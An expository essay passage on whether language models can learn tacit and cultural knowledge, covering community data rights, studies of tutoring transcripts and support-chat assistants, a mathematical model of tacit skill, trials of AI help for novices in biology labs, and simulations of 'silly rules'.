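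Azin and colleagues give examples of communities that have acted on such claims. Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand, rejected companies' offers to buy its recordings and wrote its own license for the use of its language data. Inuit partners in the Arctic project said they had a right to control both their language and their knowledge, and to decide how others portray them when writing about either. They also wanted proper credit, for example when an Elder coins a new word.

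Some of the communities that Joshi and colleagues approached were skeptical about sharing traditional knowledge. Local coordinators explained the project, and the cooks consented before they began. The researchers then released the collection under a license for others to use. Individual consent may not be enough, however, if a recipe belongs to a whole village and some of its members would rather keep it private.

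Withdrawing data later is also difficult. The Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which documents a family of Indigenous languages in North America, demanded that AI repositories delete data taken from it improperly. Deleting the files can stop new users from downloading them, but it doesn't remove what a model has already learned.

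## Expert tutors: learning from what they did and from what they said

When a tutor teaches by text message, the transcript contains most of the lesson, whereas a recipe only describes cooking. Text tutoring is therefore a good test of whether a language model can learn more from a record of what experts did than from their own explanations of how they teach.

In the 1980s, developers relied on experts' explanations to build expert systems, programs with hundreds or thousands of "if…then" rules taken from interviews. These programs helped to diagnose diseases and recommend loans, but *The Economics of Generative AI* (Brynjolfsson and Li, 2024) reports that they had limited commercial success. One reason may be that experts could not state everything they knew.

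### What experienced teachers could explain

For *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (2023), Wang, Zhang and colleagues collected 700 excerpts from online math lessons for first to fifth graders in a US school district. Each excerpt ended with a pupil's mistake and a novice tutor's reply. Experienced teachers then wrote the replies they would have given.

For several months, the researchers met two of these teachers every week to discuss what the teachers had noticed in each mistake, how they wanted to react and why. These discussions produced a three-step account of the teachers' decisions, which two other teachers checked. The teacher first works out the type of error, such as a guess or a careless slip. The teacher then chooses a strategy, such as asking a question or simplifying the problem, and finally identifies its purpose, such as motivating the pupil. The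 account lists options for each step.

The researchers tested whether these decisions improved GPT-4's replies. Teachers who did not know where each reply came from rated it against the novice tutor's, from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better). The examples in the table are replies to a pupil who thought that 15 − 6 was 11.

| Source of the reply | Example | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Novice tutor | "That was a good effort." | 0 (the comparison) |
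| Experienced teacher | Counts down six numbers from 15 to reach 9 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4 alone | Praises the pupil for a correct answer | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 with the teachers' decisions | Splits 15 into 10 and 5, takes 6 from the 10 and adds the 5 back | 0.83 |
| GPT-4 with its own choices from the lists | Asks whether the pupil is sure and suggests trying again | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 with random choices from the lists | Gives the answer, 9 | 0.26 |

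The teachers had therefore put something useful into words. GPT-4's replies were worse with random choices than with none, so the teachers' choices helped because they matched the strategy to the pupil.

### Guidance drawn from transcripts

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, used the same lessons to test whether a model could produce better guidance than the teachers had. They asked a later model, GPT-4o, to describe the decisions that expert math teachers make before replying to a mistake. In one version, GPT-4o relied only on its training. In another, it also received 320 of the conversations, each with both the novice's and the expert's reply. A third version also required the guidance to have three steps, like the teachers' account. GPT-4o's training data ended about two weeks before Wang and colleagues published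 their work, so it could not have recalled that account.

When it was free to choose the format, GPT-4o produced eight steps from the transcripts: identify the mistake, acknowledge the pupil's effort, clarify the concept, ask probing questions, give a corrective example, encourage another attempt, check understanding and end with encouragement.

GPT-4o then used each set of guidance to reply to 122 mistakes from other conversations. It also scored the replies out of ten for usefulness, caring and sounding human, and the researchers averaged the three scores.

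| Guidance | Points above GPT-4o's replies without guidance |
|---|---|
| The teachers' account | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o's guidance without transcripts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's guidance from transcripts, in three steps | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o's guidance from transcripts, in any format | 0.72 |

The free-format guidance from transcripts scored 0.246 points higher than the teachers' account and 0.284 points higher than GPT-4o's guidance without transcripts. The second comparison is more informative for cultural practices because the same model wrote both sets of guidance, so the transcripts must have added something that it did not produce from its training alone. The experienced teachers' own replies scored 0.675 points below the best set, about the same as GPT-4o without guidance.

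One pupil worked out 6 × 9 + 2 as 99. GPT-4o, given no guidance, went through the calculation and gave the answer, 56. When it had guidance it had written itself, it asked the pupil what 6 times 9 was, and what they got when they added 2.

### Novices who read the guidance

Cho and colleagues also tested whether the guidance helped people. Their sample, after exclusions, was 456 US adults who had never tutored math. Most read one of the four sets of guidance, with three examples of expert replies, while a comparison group received no guidance. Everyone then replied to five pupils' mistakes, and GPT-4o scored each reply against an expert's reply to the same mistake.

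Novices without guidance scored 0.84 points below the experts on the average of usefulness and caring. Those with the teachers' account scored 0.43 below, and those with the free-format guidance from transcripts scored 0.09 above, a difference that could be due to chance. Including the score for sounding human in the average changed these figures to 0.69 below, 0.31 below and 0.12 above.

The estimates are so uncertain that none of the four groups with guidance differed clearly from the experts, so they don't show that only the transcripts brought novices up to the experts' level. The direct comparison is better evidence. Novices with guidance from transcripts scored about 0.52 points higher than those with the teachers' account.

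Nearly all of that lead came from how caring the replies were, and the two groups' replies were about equally useful. The guidance from transcripts told novices to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, which is easy to do. About 60 per cent of these novices' replies opened with something like "Good try", compared with about 40 per cent among novices given guidance that GPT-4o wrote without transcripts. The teachers' account mentioned encouragement only as one option among many.

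Expert tutoring takes more than praise. In one of the original lessons, a pupil thought Mike had 10 left after eating 3 of his 4 cookies. The novice tutor called this a good try and awarded a point. The experienced teacher also praised the attempt, but then suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three Mike had eaten.

Teachers can easily tell a novice to start with praise, and these four may not have thought to stress it. Collins would call this relational tacit knowledge, which people could state but have not. But the transcripts seem to have contained more than that, because they made GPT-4o's own replies more useful than the teachers' account did. The novices may have needed more than a few minutes to absorb the rest.

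### Was it the transcripts or the format?

The teachers' account also took a different form from the best guidance drawn from transcripts. It listed options, which helps someone who can already judge which one fits, whereas the transcript guidance gave eight direct instructions that a novice can follow straight away. When GPT-4o had to condense the lessons from the transcripts into three steps, their lead over the teachers' account shrank to 0.15 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Novices who read the three-step version did no better than those who read the teachers' account.

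Some of the eight steps probably did not come from the transcripts. Each conversation stopped at the expert's first reply, so the transcripts contained no examples of an expert checking a pupil's understanding afterwards or ending a lesson with encouragement. GPT-4o more likely learned those steps from general advice on teaching.

Cho and colleagues considered whether GPT-4o had merely copied the experts' style. They varied the number of conversations it received. Guidance based on one to three conversations was unreliable, and apparently worse than guidance based on none. With many more, the scores rose and then leveled off. They take this as evidence that the model learned how experts make decisions. But learning a style also takes more than a few examples, so the pattern fits both explanations.

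They also tried replacing the guidance with advice on correcting students' writing. This did worse, even after they swapped in mathematical terms, so math vocabulary alone did not explain the result. But a Georgia college's general tips for tutors scored about as well overall as the guidance from transcripts, though replies based on the tips were more caring and less useful. The guidance from transcripts scored higher overall only when GPT-4o could search all 420 conversations set aside for training.

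People wrote the college's tips, so the tips' success suggests that experts can give a better account in words than the teachers did. The study shows that transcripts improved on one careful set of interviews, not that records are always better than explanations. The teachers' account was also far from harmful, unlike some of the theories that participants in the wheel experiment passed on.

### How far to trust the scores

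GPT-4o both wrote the guidance and scored the replies, so the scores may have been biased toward its own patterns of teaching. The main results held when the researchers used Grok 4 Fast, a model from another company, as the rater. They also repeated the part of the study on guidance for models, this time using only Anthropic's models. The results with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were broadly similar, although Sonnet's guidance worked about as well when it was written without transcripts. Both models were trained after the lessons were published, so their training data may have included them. With Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, guidance from transcripts did not help.

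Eight people who had tutored math checked some of GPT-4o's scores. On a scale where 1 means that two raters ranked the replies in the same order, their agreement with GPT-4o was 0.71 overall, 0.79 for caring and 0.54 for usefulness, which matters more for learning. With this level of agreement, GPT-4o's scores can separate good replies from poor ones, but they are weak evidence that a lead of a quarter of a point is real.

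Cho and colleagues changed the definition of usefulness to favor replies that help pupils correct themselves over replies that give the answer, which may have put the experienced teachers at a disadvantage. The teacher who counted down from 15 to 9 would lose marks under this rule, though some pupils may need to see the method. In the earlier study, the human raters did not have this rule, and they preferred the teachers' replies to those of every version of GPT-4.

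The task was also narrow, covering one reply to one mistake in elementary math. The teachers wrote their replies afterwards, without a child waiting for an answer. GPT-4o recovered a procedure that raters liked, but neither study measured whether pupils learned anything. This leaves the function of the procedure's steps untested and the evidence for skill incomplete.

A trial with pupils could settle much of this. Some tutors would use the guidance from transcripts, and others would use the teachers' account rewritten as eight direct steps that begin with praise. If the first group's pupils did better on similar problems a week later, the transcripts would have supplied something useful that the teachers had left out.

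### Customer support, where the record includes results

Customer support by chat is another practice that people carry out mostly in words, and companies record how each conversation ends. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents at a large company that sells business software. Some agents received an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested replies during the chat. They could use, edit or ignore the suggestions.

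The assistant's developers had trained it on past chats labeled with results, such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took, and had given extra weight to chats by top performers. Top performers tend to ask more questions before offering a solution, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that managers often just told agents to work faster, without explaining how. The assistant could instead suggest a suitable question when an agent needed one.

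Agents had been solving about two problems an hour, and the assistant raised this by 15 per cent on average. The least skilled fifth solved 36 per cent more, while the most skilled fifth solved no more than before and the quality of their work fell slightly. With the assistant, agents with two months' experience did as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience. We would expect this pattern if the assistant was passing on methods that the best agents already knew. The less skilled agents also began to write more like the more skilled ones.

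Some of the improvement seems to have lasted without the assistant. When technical failures cut off its suggestions, agents who had used it still finished chats faster than before they received it. The gain was larger for those who had used it for longer, and appeared only among those who had followed its advice closely. Failures were rare, so these estimates are rough.

The assistant shortened chats most on moderately rare problems, by 14 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for the most common problems and 11 per cent for the rarest. Agents already knew how to handle common problems, and the assistant had few past chats to learn from for very rare ones. When it had too little data on a topic, it made no suggestion.

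Managers decided who received the assistant first, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but a small randomized pilot produced similar results. The assistant also improved agents' English and linked to technical documents, so the top performers' methods cannot explain the whole gain. The study did not compare the assistant with advice written by the top performers. It therefore supports learning from records but does not show that records are better than explanations.

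Faster work is also not always better. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes an experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba in which AI assistance shortened support chats and raised customers' ratings. But there was no detectable fall in the number of customers who had to try again, and the tool may have disrupted the work of the best agents.

Using the records can also make later records less useful. In the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, top performers followed the assistant's suggestions more and more, although these slightly lowered the quality of their chats. If they stop working out their own solutions, future models will have fewer good examples to learn from.

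### Why hands and materials are harder

Both studies gave the models examples of better and worse ways of doing the same thing, which recipes usually lack. Each tutoring transcript paired a novice's reply with an expert's. The support chats included both failures and successes, and the result was usually known within an hour. Records of cassava processing contain no such contrast where every cook follows the same steps.

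The novices in the tutoring study could also use the guidance immediately, because they already knew how to subtract and be kind, and they only had to type a sentence. A cook who reads that she should press the pulp until it is dry enough needs practice as well as instructions, like Polanyi's cyclist, because she still has to learn what "dry enough" feels like.

Transcripts can miss important details even when the whole lesson takes place online. Cho and colleagues had to leave out 158 of their 280 test conversations because the excerpts did not state the math problem in full. Wang and colleagues explain that tutors sometimes showed the problem on a shared whiteboard instead of typing it. In a kitchen or a workshop, much more of what matters happens outside the conversation.

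Records of physical work would therefore need to include data such as weights, temperatures, photographs or video, as well as words. For example, a transcript of conversations among the builders of early TEA lasers might not have included the length of the lead to the top electrode, because few of them knew that it mattered, but a photograph of a working laser would have shown it.

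## Novices at a laboratory bench with and without a language model

Teachers pass on physical skills that they cannot fully describe. A riding instructor may say little more than "back straight", yet many pupils come to ride much as the instructor does. Miton and DeDeo (2022), in *The cultural transmission of tacit knowledge*, use mathematics to explain how so little instruction can be enough. Their explanation also suggests what a language model could do for a beginner at a laboratory bench, and other researchers have since tested that idea.

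### A few corrections and a task that pushes back

Miton and DeDeo describe a skill as a set of small choices, or facets. For example, a rider can lower or raise the hands and relax or straighten the back. These choices affect each other because of how the rider, horse and saddle are built. Some combinations take less effort or feel smoother than others, and a rider can notice this without knowing why.

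In the simplest version, each facet has two options, written as +1 and −1. The probability that a learner settles on a particular pattern of choices is

P(pattern) = exp(β × Σ *r*ᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ + τ × Σ *t*ᵢσᵢ) ÷ *Z*

The first sum stands for the task. The learner's choice for facet *i* is σᵢ. The number *r*ᵢⱼ, between −1 and +1, is positive if facets *i* and *j* work better with the same setting and negative if they work better with opposite settings, so *r*ᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ is positive whenever the two choices suit each other. β is how closely the learner attends to this feedback.

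The second sum represents the teacher. If the teacher corrects facet *i*, *t*ᵢ is +1 or −1, whichever setting the teacher wants; otherwise it is 0. τ is how strictly the learner obeys. Dividing by *Z* makes the probabilities of all the possible patterns add up to 1.

The smallest example has six facets, each with two options, written as 1 and 0. The second and sixth facets, for instance, work better with opposite settings. No pattern satisfies every constraint, just as three people cannot all wear different colors when there are only two colors. The pattern 111000 breaks two constraints, 001001 breaks four and 101100 breaks six.

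If every constraint has strength 1, β is 1, and the formula counts each pair of facets once, then each broken constraint divides a pattern's probability by *e*², or about 7.4. A learner without a teacher is therefore about 55 times as likely to settle on 111000 as on 001001. But 000111 is exactly as likely as 111000, because the constraints concern only whether two facets match, and reversing every facet doesn't change which ones match. So the learner cannot work out from the task's feedback which of these two patterns other people use.

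A teacher who wants 111000 has to correct only the third facet, to 1, and the sixth, to 0. This rules out 000111 and 001001, and the learner finds the other four settings by doing whatever works most smoothly. Feedback also maintains the skill. If the fourth facet slips from 0 to 1, it clashes with the third and the fifth, and the learner can make small changes until the awkwardness goes away, without knowing which facet had slipped.

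### Why most learners succeed and the rest end up far away

Thirty facets can form more than a billion patterns. Correcting four facets still leaves about 67 million, yet in Miton and DeDeo's simulation about 70 per cent of learners arrived at exactly the teacher's pattern. Learners who copied each facet separately, with a 15 per cent chance of error on each, would reproduce all 30 less than 1 per cent of the time. To match the 70 per cent, their error rate on each facet would have to be only about 1 per cent.

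The learners who failed often failed badly, and as many ended up 20 facets away from the teacher's pattern as ended up three away. When a learner gets one facet wrong, the facets connected to it tend to adjust to the mistake until the bad habits support one another. Some people who learn to juggle two balls, for example, pass one from hand to hand instead of throwing it. This works, so they have little reason to change. Correcting a single habit would make the whole movement feel worse, and a learner with many such habits may do better to start again.

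A whole group can lose a practice in the same way. In the simulation, students in each generation vote on which version to teach next. The original usually wins, but occasionally a different version does, often one that fits the task less well. Several similar patterns may then work equally well, so students who drift away from the new version get no clear signal to return. The practice keeps changing until the group happens to find another stable pattern. To recover the original, the group would have to change many facets at once, because the patterns in between work worse. Miton and DeDeo conclude that a group is unlikely to do this except by accident.

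These results come from simulated learners who obeyed the teacher almost perfectly, with constraints chosen at random. Miton and DeDeo found the best facets to correct by testing them on these learners, whereas a human teacher might need years to find them. The explanation also requires the task to give quick feedback, so it fits making cassava bread better than removing cassava's slow-acting poison.

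### What written advice could supply

On this account, written advice can partly replace a teacher for someone who has the materials at hand. The advice needs to supply only a few settings, and the learner can correct many of the others by working with the materials. A short note might even revive a lost practice if it recorded the right four facets out of 30, although its writer might not know which four.

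Unlike a printed page, a teacher can also watch the learner and choose the next correction accordingly. A language model can respond to what the learner reports, but a beginner may not notice the detail that matters or know what to call it. Bad advice could be worse than none, since a learner who follows it may settle into the wrong pattern, much as misleading theories in the wheel experiment led people away from better designs.

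A system that has only text gets no help from the materials. Suppose it knows the four settings a teacher would correct and has a 95 per cent chance of inferring each of the other 26. If its errors are independent, it will get the whole pattern right only about 26 per cent of the time. It could do better if it had learned enough about bodies or materials to work out how the settings fit together.

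### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site tested how much language models helped beginners use real laboratory equipment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The trial was meant to test whether the models could help untrained people misuse biology, so the tasks together resembled the work of making a virus. Participants used safer materials, and safety officers supervised them.

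The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without language models, and 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models, then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

Nobody taught the novices the laboratory work. They received a goal for each task and had to find a method, choose supplies and learn to use the equipment themselves. They could make as many attempts as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

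The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the percentages for each task.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and language models |
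|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 78 | 82 |
| Growing cells | 55 | 69 |
| Assembling DNA | 18 | 16 |
| Producing a virus | 12 | 18 |
| Measuring genetic material | 7 | 10 |

The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was large enough to rule out chance. The strongest evidence came from growing cells, where this group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80 per cent of those with language models grew cells successfully, compared with 63 per cent of those without. This difference is less likely to be due to chance.

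Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them, more people with language models than without completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who starts a task early and gets far into it is counted at every step along the way. A few such people could put their group ahead at most of the steps.

After seeing the results, the researchers pooled the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that language models made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so the models may have helped people a good deal or slightly hindered them.

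Few participants completed the core tasks, but those who succeeded at one of the harder tasks often succeeded at the other. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing a virus, only about 2 per cent of the internet group and 3 per cent of the language-model group would have managed both. Miton and DeDeo's account predicts that some learners will master a whole practice while others fail at much of it. But differences in ability or persistence could produce the same pattern, and the trial was not designed to tell these explanations apart.

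### Troubleshooting on paper and at the bench

Language models had done much better on written tests. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an essay that one of the trial's researchers wrote for METR, which evaluates AI systems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with access to language models were also about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as beginners without it.

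A written troubleshooting question usually gives the facts needed to answer it. At the bench, a beginner has to notice that something has gone wrong, decide which details matter and describe them. Hong and colleagues add that experts write the test questions in technical language and can recognize a bad answer or ask a useful follow-up question. A beginner may be unable to do either.

Developers have begun to test for these difficulties. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, introduces a test that uses raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. OpenAI points out that tests built from images selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results.

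Newer models also have trouble deciding what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points and asked them to choose the next step. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, but the best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41 per cent of the criteria based on what the laboratories had decided. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the knowledge they needed. Language models had a similar problem with taboos, which they could often state but did not apply to an ordinary request.

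### Why the language models helped so little

The small number of successes is part of the explanation. One more success among the people with language models would have made the groups' completion rates almost equal, and two more would have put that group ahead. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent without language models and 40.4 per cent with them. Because far fewer people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It therefore cannot show that the models had no effect, although the 5.2 per cent completion rate with them was far below the planned rate.

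Missing tacit knowledge may also have held people back. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may be a better way to teach people how to keep a sample clean or recognize healthy cells. Some of this is what Collins calls somatic tacit knowledge. But language models seemed to help most with growing cells, which depends heavily on such knowledge. More than half the people without a model succeeded at that task, many more than the researchers had expected. Beginners could evidently acquire much of this skill from videos, text and practice, without a teacher beside them.

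Participants may also have used the language models poorly. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40 per cent never uploaded a picture, even though an image might have shown a problem they could not describe. Participants who used the models more were not more successful at growing cells, but this may be because people who are struggling ask more questions, so better use might still have helped. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with language models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

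In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) analyzed participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks and found that the models also gave bad advice. Before assembling DNA, participants had to make choices that required only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the language-model group as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of them (21 per cent) succeeded at the task, which made a lack of hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

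However, many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had made choices that could have worked. If the 12 successes came from these 29, the success rate for the hands-on part was 41 per cent. The true rate for the whole group could be lower, since those who chose wrongly might also have failed at the bench.

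This is strong evidence that a lack of physical skill was not the only problem, because a language model should be able to help with a choice that requires no physical skill. But 17 of the 29 still failed after choosing correctly, so bad advice at this stage cannot explain all the failures. Feedback from the materials may have been little help to people who had chosen wrongly, because a failed result would not have shown whether their choice or their technique was at fault.

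A future trial could separate the limits of text from the mistakes of language models by adding a group who could ask an experienced biologist for help, but only in writing. If this group did no better than the people with language models, written advice itself might be the obstacle. If it did much better, the language models must have been giving worse advice than text allows. Another group could work with the same biologist standing next to them, to measure how much more a teacher can help by watching.

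### Ten beginners at Los Alamos

A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico gave more encouraging results. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a common three-day procedure with bacteria. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Three of the five with the model completed the procedure on their first attempt, and one of the five without it did.

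With only ten people, this result could easily be luck. If the same four people would have succeeded with or without the model, a random split would put at least three of them in the model group about 26 per cent of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the successes do not show what the model could do alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend that such studies focus on recording how people use the models rather than on reaching statistical significance.

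The researchers saw a good example of advice without feedback in early tests, when volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and sound as well as text. It often told them to press a red button on machines that had no red button. A person standing at the machine could see the mistake immediately but might still not know what to press instead. The problem seemed to go away when the researchers switched to o1, although participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

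### Forecasts and newer models

Before the Active Site results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median predictions for the share of participants who would complete the core tasks in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Group | Internet only | Internet and language models |
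|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12 | 27 |
| Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | 8 | 16 |
| Virology experts | 30 | 40 |
| Actual result | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Of the forecasters, the virologists overestimated both groups the most. Perhaps people who have done this work for years forget how much a beginner has to learn. If so, they might also leave things a beginner needs to know out of written instructions. But only 17 virologists took part, so the difference between them and the other forecasters is uncertain.

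After learning the results, the forecasters predicted that if Active Site repeated the trial, 7 per cent of people with language models would complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. These predictions may be too low, since Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and answer badly written questions better. Better advice would remove one obstacle, but only another trial could show how many more people would succeed.

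Published bench trials of beginners using 2026 models are hard to find. METR reports that the Active Site trial took four people more than a year to organize and cost $1.9 million. Companies released four new leading models while it was running. The AI company Reflection says in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. Its completed trial tested only written plans, and the company acknowledges that this does not measure tacit knowledge or laboratory skill. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of how well language models plan laboratory work, has the same limitation.

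### When the language model gets the feedback

Language models no longer have to rely on a beginner's description of what happened. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), researchers showed an OpenAI model photographs of a laboratory robot's work surface and asked it to direct a routine procedure with a person's help. The person told the model where the supplies were, but the model had to work out how much of each liquid the robot should move. *LabApprentice* (2026) describes a more recent system in which Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for laboratory robots and instruments.

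A language model also has to use the results it receives. Earlier studies conflicted on whether models do this when choosing a series of experiments. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) tested this by telling models which genes they had already chosen but hiding which choices had succeeded. All the language models did worse without the results, so they must have been using them to choose better.

In Miton and DeDeo's terms, such a system has the task's feedback as well as what it learned from text, so its success would not show that text alone contained the skill. A robot also avoids some of the difficulty because it is built to move liquid accurately, a skill that about a fifth of the beginners in the Active Site trial never mastered.

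## Arbitrary rules and the learning of unstated norms

People can learn a rule about dress or manners only from what others do and how they react. Breaking such a rule has no physical consequence to learn from, whereas a beginner who handles cells badly in a laboratory will eventually see them die. Every society has many rules like this, and simulations suggest that even pointless ones can help a group keep its useful rules.

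### The arrows of the Awá

Among the Awá, who are hunter-gatherers in Brazil, men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a fire and keep the finished arrows warm in smoke. Smoking may make the shaft harder and straighter, but it seems to do nothing for the feathers. The men also carry far more arrows than they need. On nine trips in one season, they took 402 arrows and used nine, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun.

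Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, use the Awá to introduce "silly rules", which a group enforces although following them has no direct effect on anyone's welfare. Important rules, such as speed limits, directly protect other people. Silly rules can still mean a great deal to those who follow them. The Awá, for example, associate bright feathers with spirits and ancestors.

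One Awá man makes arrows 2.3 meters long, with bright feathers, and the others mock him. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take this as evidence that the arrow-making practices are rules as well as habits. But the man they mock is also the only one who does not socialize with the rest of the village, so the mockery may have other causes.

### What a cheap rule can reveal

Important rules protect a group's members only if somebody will punish those who break them. A member who waits for a serious violation to learn whether anyone will may be its victim. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules offer a safer way to learn this, because members can watch how others respond to violations when little is at stake.

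They tested the idea on simulated groups of 100 members. In each interaction, an outsider can break a rule, with one member as the potential victim and another looking on. Some members always punish violations and the rest never do. The outsider obeys only if the onlooker is a punisher. Under an important rule, the potential victim gains 1 point if the outsider obeys and loses 1 point otherwise. Under a silly rule, the victim's score doesn't change either way. Signaling that they will punish slightly lowers punishers' scores. Members can leave the group for good at any time, after which they score nothing.

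Staying in the group is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers. Under an important rule, a potential victim gains an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points if 60 per cent are punishers and loses 0.2 points if only 40 per cent are, before subtracting points for signaling. Silly interactions are added to the important ones, so they do not make important ones less frequent. When nine interactions in ten are silly, members can observe ten onlookers for every one whose response affects their score.

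Members estimate the share of punishers as α ÷ (α + β), where α counts the punishers they have seen and β the non-punishers. In a settled group, members begin with α = 30 and β = 20, which gives 0.6. Meeting one non-punisher lowers the estimate only to 30 ÷ 51, or about 0.59. After a shock to their confidence, members begin with α = 1.2 and β = 0.8, which also gives 0.6, but meeting one non-punisher lowers the estimate to 1.2 ÷ 3, or 0.4. A member may then leave a group that is working well.

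| Situation | Members who punish | Members' confidence | Effect of having many silly rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled group | 60 per cent | High | The group is more likely to shrink or collapse |
| False alarm | 60 per cent | Low | The group is more likely to survive, if signaling is cheap |
| Real decline | 40 per cent | Low | The group breaks up sooner, if signaling is cheap |

After the false alarm, about 75 per cent of groups in which nine in ten interactions were silly lasted 250 important interactions per member, with an average of about 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived, which required only two remaining members. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also count the faster break-up in a real decline as a benefit, because membership is then no longer worthwhile.

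Silly rules help only if members lose little by enforcing them. If each signal loses a member 0.02 points, a member who signals in 20 interactions loses 0.4, twice what a victim can expect to gain from one important interaction. Silly rules are also a waste when members are already confident that others will punish.

The argument depends most on the assumption that punishers punish violations of every rule alike. Real people might scold a neighbor for wearing the wrong hat and do nothing about a theft, in which case seeing the hat rule enforced would falsely reassure people that theft is punished too. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) notes that societies differ substantially in their informal rules about punishment, so enforcement of silly rules may be more informative in some places than in others.

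### Practice in punishing

Silly rules could also help by giving people practice. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, tested this with simple AI agents that learned by trial and error, without language. Eight agents at a time gathered berries of 24 colors, one of which was poisonous. Each berry was worth four points, but a hundred steps after an agent ate a poisonous one, further berries were worth only one point to it. By then it had eaten many other berries, so it was hard to learn which one had harmed it.

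One version had no rules. In another, eating the poisonous berry was taboo, and an agent that ate one received a mark that only the others could see. Any agent could fire a beam that took 35 points from its target. The shooter gained 15 points for firing at a marked agent and lost 20 for firing at an unmarked one. A third version added an identical taboo on a harmless berry.

The agents learned to avoid the poison only when it was taboo, because the punishment came much sooner than the harm. They avoided it even better when a harmless berry was also taboo. For a period in the middle of training, groups with both taboos also earned more in total, even though every successful punishment lost the group 20 points.

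The agents had to learn to punish violations before they could learn to follow the taboos, because they didn't avoid a forbidden berry until eating it led to punishment. The silly taboo gave them more violations to practice punishing. Finding and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, so this practice also helped them enforce the important taboo. In later stages, the agents ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with one taboo, although twice as many colors were forbidden.

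An earlier paper, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), varied the number of agents, the number of kinds of berry and the delay before the poison acted. The extra taboo tended to help more as each of these increased, but the pattern was uneven. The benefit was largest with eight agents, for example, and smaller with nine or ten.

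The researchers set the taboos themselves and rewarded the agents for enforcing them. They acknowledge that their results do not show that human societies acquired silly rules for this reason. They also did not test a group with two useful taboos, which should give the agents the same practice and also protect them from a second poison. A silly rule is therefore most likely to help where useful rules alone give too little practice.

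### A function outside the content of the rule

If these simulations are right about human groups, a rule can have a function that studying its content would never reveal. A chemist can find out what lime does to maize, but analyzing dark feathers would never show that a rule about them helps the Awá see whether their neighbors enforce rules. The benefit would come from having some easy-to-follow rule that people enforce, so a rule requiring a different color would work just as well.

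This affects how to test whether a language model has recovered a practice's function. For maize, the model should predict that another alkali can replace the lime but that ordinary salt cannot. For the feather rule, it should predict that little would change if everyone switched to another color, but that people would be less sure of one another if they dropped all such rules. Nobody seems to have tested the feather prediction among the Awá. A model could use the explanation for the feather rule to excuse almost any custom. The simulations support that explanation only for rules that place little burden on people, so it would not justify a taboo that leaves pregnant women undernourished.

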